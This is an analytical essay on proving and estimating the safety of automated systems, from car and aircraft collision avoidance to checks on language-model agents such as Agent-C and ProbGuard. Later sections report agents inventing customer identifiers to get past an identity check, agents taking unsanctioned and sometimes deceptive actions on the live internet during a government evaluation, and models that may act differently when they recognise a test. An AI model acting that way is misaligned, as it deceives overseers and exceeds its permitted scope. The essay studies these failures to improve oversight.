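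Another problem is that the formula uses the true distance, while the car has only an estimate. If the true distance is 95 metres and the car measures 105, the formula will not trigger a response. If the car fails to detect the other vehicle at all, there is no distance to check. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors treat perception as a separate, statistical problem. They propose combining sensing systems that fail approximately independently, so that engineers can validate each one with far less driving.

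Butler and Finelli reject this assumption of independence for software. It is more plausible for a camera and a radar, which work on different physical principles, but heavy rain or an oddly shaped vehicle could cause both to fail. If each system makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 30,000 and the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If 1 per cent of one system's errors coincide with the other's, this happens about 300 times as often. The planning rules may be checkable on each trajectory, but the safety of the whole car still depends on a probability that is difficult to measure.

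RSS also permits crashes that are not the car's fault. If a truck hits a car waiting at a red light, the trajectory violates "never collide" but satisfies RSS, and any death counts towards the EU's rate. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues argue that no car can prevent every crash, and they aim for a car that never causes one. They also require the car to avoid a crash that others cause if it can do so without causing another. That is a reasonable standard for assigning blame, but a passenger would also want to know how often the car crashes.

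### ACAS X, judged both ways

ACAS X is a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS. Unusually, researchers have checked it against both kinds of requirement. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, with probabilities for the aircraft's movements and penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts. They then computed a table of penalties that the system uses to choose its advice.

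Simulated encounters give a risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system. With the system, seven of those 100 still do, and its advice causes near mid-air collisions in three other encounters. The risk ratio is 10/100, or 0.1. The system reduces the risk by 90 per cent, but it would fail a requirement that its advice never cause a near mid-air collision.

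ICAO's figure of a 20 per cent reduction compares ACAS Xa with TCAS in a similar way, so it does not show which individual encounters ACAS Xa handles badly.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) used the method described earlier to search for those encounters in simulations of an ACAS X prototype. They found likely near mid-air collisions, which gave engineers concrete encounters to study. These failures show that the prototype didn't prevent every near mid-air collision in the simulator, but like the truck's collisions, they are consistent with a low overall risk.

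A later extension by Lee and colleagues (2020) searches for encounters that end in a near mid-air collision under one system but not under another. A new system can lead to fewer near mid-air collisions overall and still do worse than the old one in some encounters, which the risk ratio alone would not show.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) took the opposite approach in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They asked in which situations a pilot who follows the system's advice is certain to avoid the other aircraft, provided that aircraft moves as the model assumes. Because the positions and speeds in their formulas are variables, one proof covers infinitely many encounters.

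For example, two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same altitude, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. The pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared. If 20 seconds pass between the advice and the moment the horizontal separation falls below 500 feet, the aircraft has climbed about 336 feet by then, more than the 100 feet needed. If only nine seconds pass, it has climbed 61 feet, so the advice came too late. To be safe, the system has to give the advice at least 10.6 seconds before the separation falls below 500 feet.

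Jeannin and colleagues then compared their proven conditions with the advice given by a development version of ACAS X. In some situations the advice did not meet the conditions, and following it could lead to a near mid-air collision in their model. Such a counterexample disproves the claim that the advice is always safe, but it does not show how likely a collision is. Some of the situations may hardly ever occur, and in others no advice may be safe by that point. The system may also correct its advice a few seconds later, so in later work they considered whether some later advice could still keep the aircraft apart.

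The proof does not cover a pilot who ignores the advice or an aircraft that turns in a way the model excludes, although simulations can include both. A developer who changes the table to remove a counterexample has to run the simulated encounters again, because the change could worsen the results in encounters that happen more often.

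## How do both kinds of requirement apply to language-model agents?

Researchers could compare the advice of ACAS X with proven conditions because the system looks up its advice in a stored table. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions, such as searching a database or issuing a refund. It has no stored table of actions, and it may act differently each time it gets the same instructions.

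Most of these actions are tool calls. The model writes a tool's name and inputs, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result is added to the text the model reads before its next step. The trajectory is the sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one task. The disturbances are the user's wording, the contents of the database and the random sampling of the model's text. Since the steps are discrete, LTL is usually enough to express the rules.

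### Two rules and their predicates

Suppose an agent must never delete a record before a backup exists. For each record r, the rule is

□(delete(r) → backup exists(r)).

Another version follows the pattern of the earlier junction rule:

((¬delete(r)) U make backup(r)) ∨ □¬delete(r).

This version restricts only the order of events. An agent can satisfy it by making a backup, deleting the backup and then deleting the record. The first version rules that out, but the checking program has to look for the backup when the agent deletes the record instead of relying on a log of the agent's actions.

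The rule "always obtain confirmation before payment" can use the same pattern for each payment p:

((¬pay(p)) U confirmed(p)) ∨ □¬pay(p).

Here p has to include the recipient and the amount. Otherwise, a customer's agreement to pay £10 would also authorise a later payment of £1,000.

| Predicate | What can check it |
|---|---|
| The agent is about to delete record r | a program that reads the tool call |
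| A backup of r exists | a program that queries the storage system |
| The backup works | a program that restores it and compares the two |
| The user confirmed the payment | a program, if the user presses a button; a person or a language model, if the user replies in words |
| The user understood the payment | only a fallible judge |

If the judge can make mistakes, a strict rule holds only with some probability. Suppose an agent tries to pay without real consent in 5 per cent of tasks, and the judge wrongly accepts 2 per cent of these attempts. Then 0.1 per cent of tasks contain an unconfirmed payment, even though the program applies the formula every time. If the agent rewords its request and tries up to ten times, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge accepts at least one attempt in about 18 per cent of those tasks, or 0.9 per cent of all tasks.

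### Checking every tool call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a program that checks each tool call before it runs:

1. The model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules require, such as which customer placed an order.
3. It adds the call to the trajectory so far and translates the trajectory and the rules into logical formulas.
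4. An automatic solver determines whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If so, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Agent-C blocks any call that would complete a bad prefix, whereas an ordinary monitor reports it afterwards. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera. With a safeguard that used a language model as the judge, the agent disclosed the order details without checking who was asking. Agent-C made the agent look up the customer first and confirm that the order was theirs.

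Kamath and colleagues' central theorem is that if the trajectory so far complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trajectory with that call added also complies. They apply this at every step to prove that every run that ends normally complies. A run ends in an error state if the model stops before doing something the rules require, such as closing a file it opened. Such a run may break the rule about closing files, but it can't have deleted a record too early, because Agent-C would have blocked that call.

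The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If a colleague removes a backup just after Agent-C has checked that it exists, the agent may delete the only copy of a record. The developers' lookup functions also have to return correct answers, and the rules have to express what their author meant. The guarantee doesn't depend on the solver finishing in time, because Agent-C blocks a call unless the solver approves it. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent writes to the user or actions that bypass the tools.

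Kamath and colleagues added a tool whose only function is to record the user's approval in the trajectory. The agent apparently calls this tool itself, so Agent-C can guarantee that an approval was recorded before an action, but not that the user gave it.

Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks (115 retail and 50 airline) in which another language model plays the customer.

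| Model | Tasks | Complied, without and with Agent-C | Complied and completed the task, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| | Airline | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| | Airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7%, 100% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
| | Airline | 35.3%, 100% | 17.3%, 35.8% |

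The theorem predicts 100 per cent compliance, so those scores mainly confirm that the program works as designed. They would not reveal a badly written rule if the scoring used the same rule. The completion figures are more informative, since an agent that refused every request would also score 100 per cent on compliance. Even the best agent failed to complete about a fifth of the retail tasks and more than half of the airline tasks.

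With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds, or by 44 per cent, and memory use by about 3 per cent. When Agent-C rejects a call from an open model, it can go back to the part that broke the rule. It has to request a whole new call from commercial models, because their providers don't reveal the probability of every possible next piece of text. When Kamath and colleagues requested whole new calls from the smaller Qwen3-8B, retail completion fell from 42.1 to 36.5 per cent.

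### Does blocking an action save the task?

Dantas and colleagues consider checks during a run the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but note that the guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. They also describe a study on τ-bench with much less encouraging results than those of Kamath and colleagues. The study's safeguard blocked up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions by two open models, but in most settings fewer than 5 per cent of tasks ended both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents made up customer identifiers to get past the identity check. Dantas and colleagues call the loss of task success the verifier tax and give the finding their lowest certainty rating, partly because nobody has replicated it.

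Small models alone probably don't explain the difference, because Agent-C raised Qwen3-8B's retail completion from 11.3 to 42.1 per cent. Agent-C has the model generate a permitted alternative after a rejected call, and it checks the identifier against the owner of the order, so inventing an identifier does little to help. Those features may account for some of the gap, but the two studies used different models and safeguards, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

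Some tools check an agent's workflow before anything runs. One of them, AgentProof, examined 18 workflows and found that 55 per cent failed a rule about human approval. Checking in advance requires a complete map of the possible steps, which most agents don't have because they choose their steps as they go. The verified systems in the survey handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may take hundreds.

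Only one of the 38 studies used a probabilistic model. The true number is probably a little higher, because a repeat search in September 2026 found ten relevant earlier studies that the original search had missed.

### Predicting a violation from logged runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a run will stay safe, given its current state. One example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

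Engineers choose the predicates that matter, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each moment of a logged run becomes a list of true and false values, and the program counts how often one list follows another. In one example, the state "stove off, agent in kitchen" occurred 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 16.8 per cent. The transition probabilities form a Markov chain. For household agents, the program also adds 1 to the count of every physically plausible transition, so that those missing from the logs don't get a probability of zero.

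During a new run, a model checker uses a PCTL query to compute the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. ProbGuard intervenes if this probability is below a chosen threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.9, an estimate of 0.86 triggers an intervention. The intervention either stops the agent or adds a warning to the text that the language model reads.

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios, but the length of the warning depended on the threshold:

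| Threshold | Average warning time, shortest and longest scenario | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s and 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s and 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s and 38.66 s | 100% |

At the threshold that gave 38.66 seconds of warning, the alarm also went off on every safe run. At a threshold of 0.3, the alarm gave less than a second of warning in three of the seven scenarios. The safe runs came from only six scenarios, too few to show that false alarms are rare.

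The household tests used a language-model agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent worked better than stopping it early. With warnings, the agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did with stopping below 0.3, and about half as many runs were unsafe. But a failure rate of 14.1 per cent is still high, and the 0.9 threshold does not limit it because the agent can ignore the warning.

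Wang and colleagues learned each Markov chain from only 30 runs. They calculated that they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving, and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks, to be 95 per cent confident that the estimated probability of staying safe was within 0.1 of the true value. Even that error would be a hundred times a limit of 0.001, so ProbGuard's estimates can't show that an agent meets a strict limit, though they can help decide when to intervene.

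More runs would not fix a poor choice of predicates. A language model's next action depends on the whole conversation, while the next step in a Markov chain depends only on the current state. Suppose one agent read a malicious instruction ten steps ago and another did not. If both are in the kitchen with the stove on, the chain gives them the same probability of staying safe.

### Three layers of guarantees

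*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. In the paper's example, a language model directs a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. One layer checks the plan against rest hours and privacy rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. A second uses current data to check whether the robot may enter each room, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a medical procedure. A third limits speed and force while the robot moves.

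Each layer relies on what the one before it guarantees. Let p₁ be the probability that the first guarantee holds, p₂ the probability that the second holds given the first, and p₃ the probability that the third holds given both. Then

P(safe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

If each probability is 0.99, the result is about 0.970. If engineers know only the overall probability for each layer, the union bound still guarantees at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97. The true value could be as high as 0.99 if all three layers fail in the same runs, which is plausible when they use the same language model. The bound is then valid but may be too pessimistic to be useful.

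Bensalem and colleagues argue that a proof that the agent never fails, which some people would prefer, is the wrong goal for a whole system whose model and surroundings both behave randomly. They concede that three checks take time, so they limit the proposal to agents that plan slowly enough to allow for them. They also concede that a layer could achieve a perfect guarantee by blocking everything.

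The claim that three layers are "required" is less convincing. Bensalem and colleagues say that a single component doing all three checks reproduces the layers internally, which makes the claim almost true by definition. An agent that only issues refunds has no speed or force to control, so it is unclear what its third layer would do. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative probabilities in their worked example and list estimating real ones as an open problem.

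### Ten runs out of 122

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cyber security evaluation 122 times with agents based on several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The Institute counted 19 such actions, some of them deceptive. According to the Institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the activity took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, and the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

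Any one of the ten runs refutes the claim that these agents never act outside the scope of a test. As a share of all runs, ten is 8.2 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval of 4.0 to 14.6 per cent. (The Wilson formula, another common choice, gives 4.5 to 14.4.)

This is not the failure rate of agents in ordinary use. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the Institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber security filters. The agents were also working on hacking problems, which most users never ask agents to do.

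The figure also pools seven models, so it doesn't describe any one of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of the ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in the remaining run. If the Institute had divided all the runs about equally among the models, each would have had about 17 runs, and the failure rate for Mythos 5 would be 9 in 17, or 53 per cent, with an interval of 28 to 77 per cent. The five models with no failures would each have about 17 clean runs, which is compatible with a failure probability of up to 16 per cent.

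Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would be even worse, because Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours.

### Forecasting rare outputs

A company that handles millions of requests needs to know about failures too rare to appear in 122 runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways of estimating such probabilities in small language models. One was importance sampling over the model's inputs. The other was to fit a probability distribution to the model's scores for possible outputs and extrapolate to the rare one. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But both need a precise distribution of inputs, which is hard to specify for the requests real users send.

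In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from a sample of queries. They estimate the probability p that the language model produces a harmful output for each query, then study how the largest p grows with the number of queries. In their statistical model, each tenfold increase in queries divides −ln of the largest p by about the same factor.

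Suppose −ln p is 16 for the worst of 1,000 queries (a probability of about 1 in 9 million) and 8 for the worst of 10,000 (0.03 per cent). The forecast is then 4 for the worst of 100,000 (1.8 per cent) and 2 for the worst of a million (13.5 per cent). Asking each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not produce the harmful output, although a million queries would include one that often produces it. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

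### When tested runs differ from later ones

All of these estimates assume that later runs resemble the tested ones. Bensalem and colleagues warn that ordinary statistical bounds don't apply to agents, because each step depends on the steps before it. This means the steps aren't independent trials, but whole runs can still be independent if each one starts afresh.

The runs in the Institute's tests may not have been independent. Scientific American reports that some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. In the extreme case, nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions would have gone wrong only because of what the first one left behind. Excluding those nine from the 122 runs would leave one spontaneous failure in 113, or 0.9 per cent. The runs also covered only two challenges, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would behave on a third.

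An estimate also goes out of date when the developer replaces the model, and Bensalem and colleagues say engineers must then estimate the probabilities again from new runs. Agent-C's theorem still holds after such a change because it does not depend on how the model chooses its calls, so engineers only have to measure the completion rate again.

Users change too, sometimes in response to the agent. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 7.0 per cent of ordinary retail tasks, but in 76.5 per cent of 17 tasks in which the customer tried to make it break them. If 1 per cent of customers behave like that, the overall rate is 7.7 per cent. If word spreads that the agent is easy to cheat and the share of such customers rises to 20 per cent, the overall rate is 20.9 per cent.

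Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, perhaps from an invented company name or an unusually convenient set of tools. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of tests and never fails those, but fails 1 per cent of all other tasks. The measured failure rate will be 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the rate in real use. Running more of the same tests will make the estimate more precise but will not correct this error.
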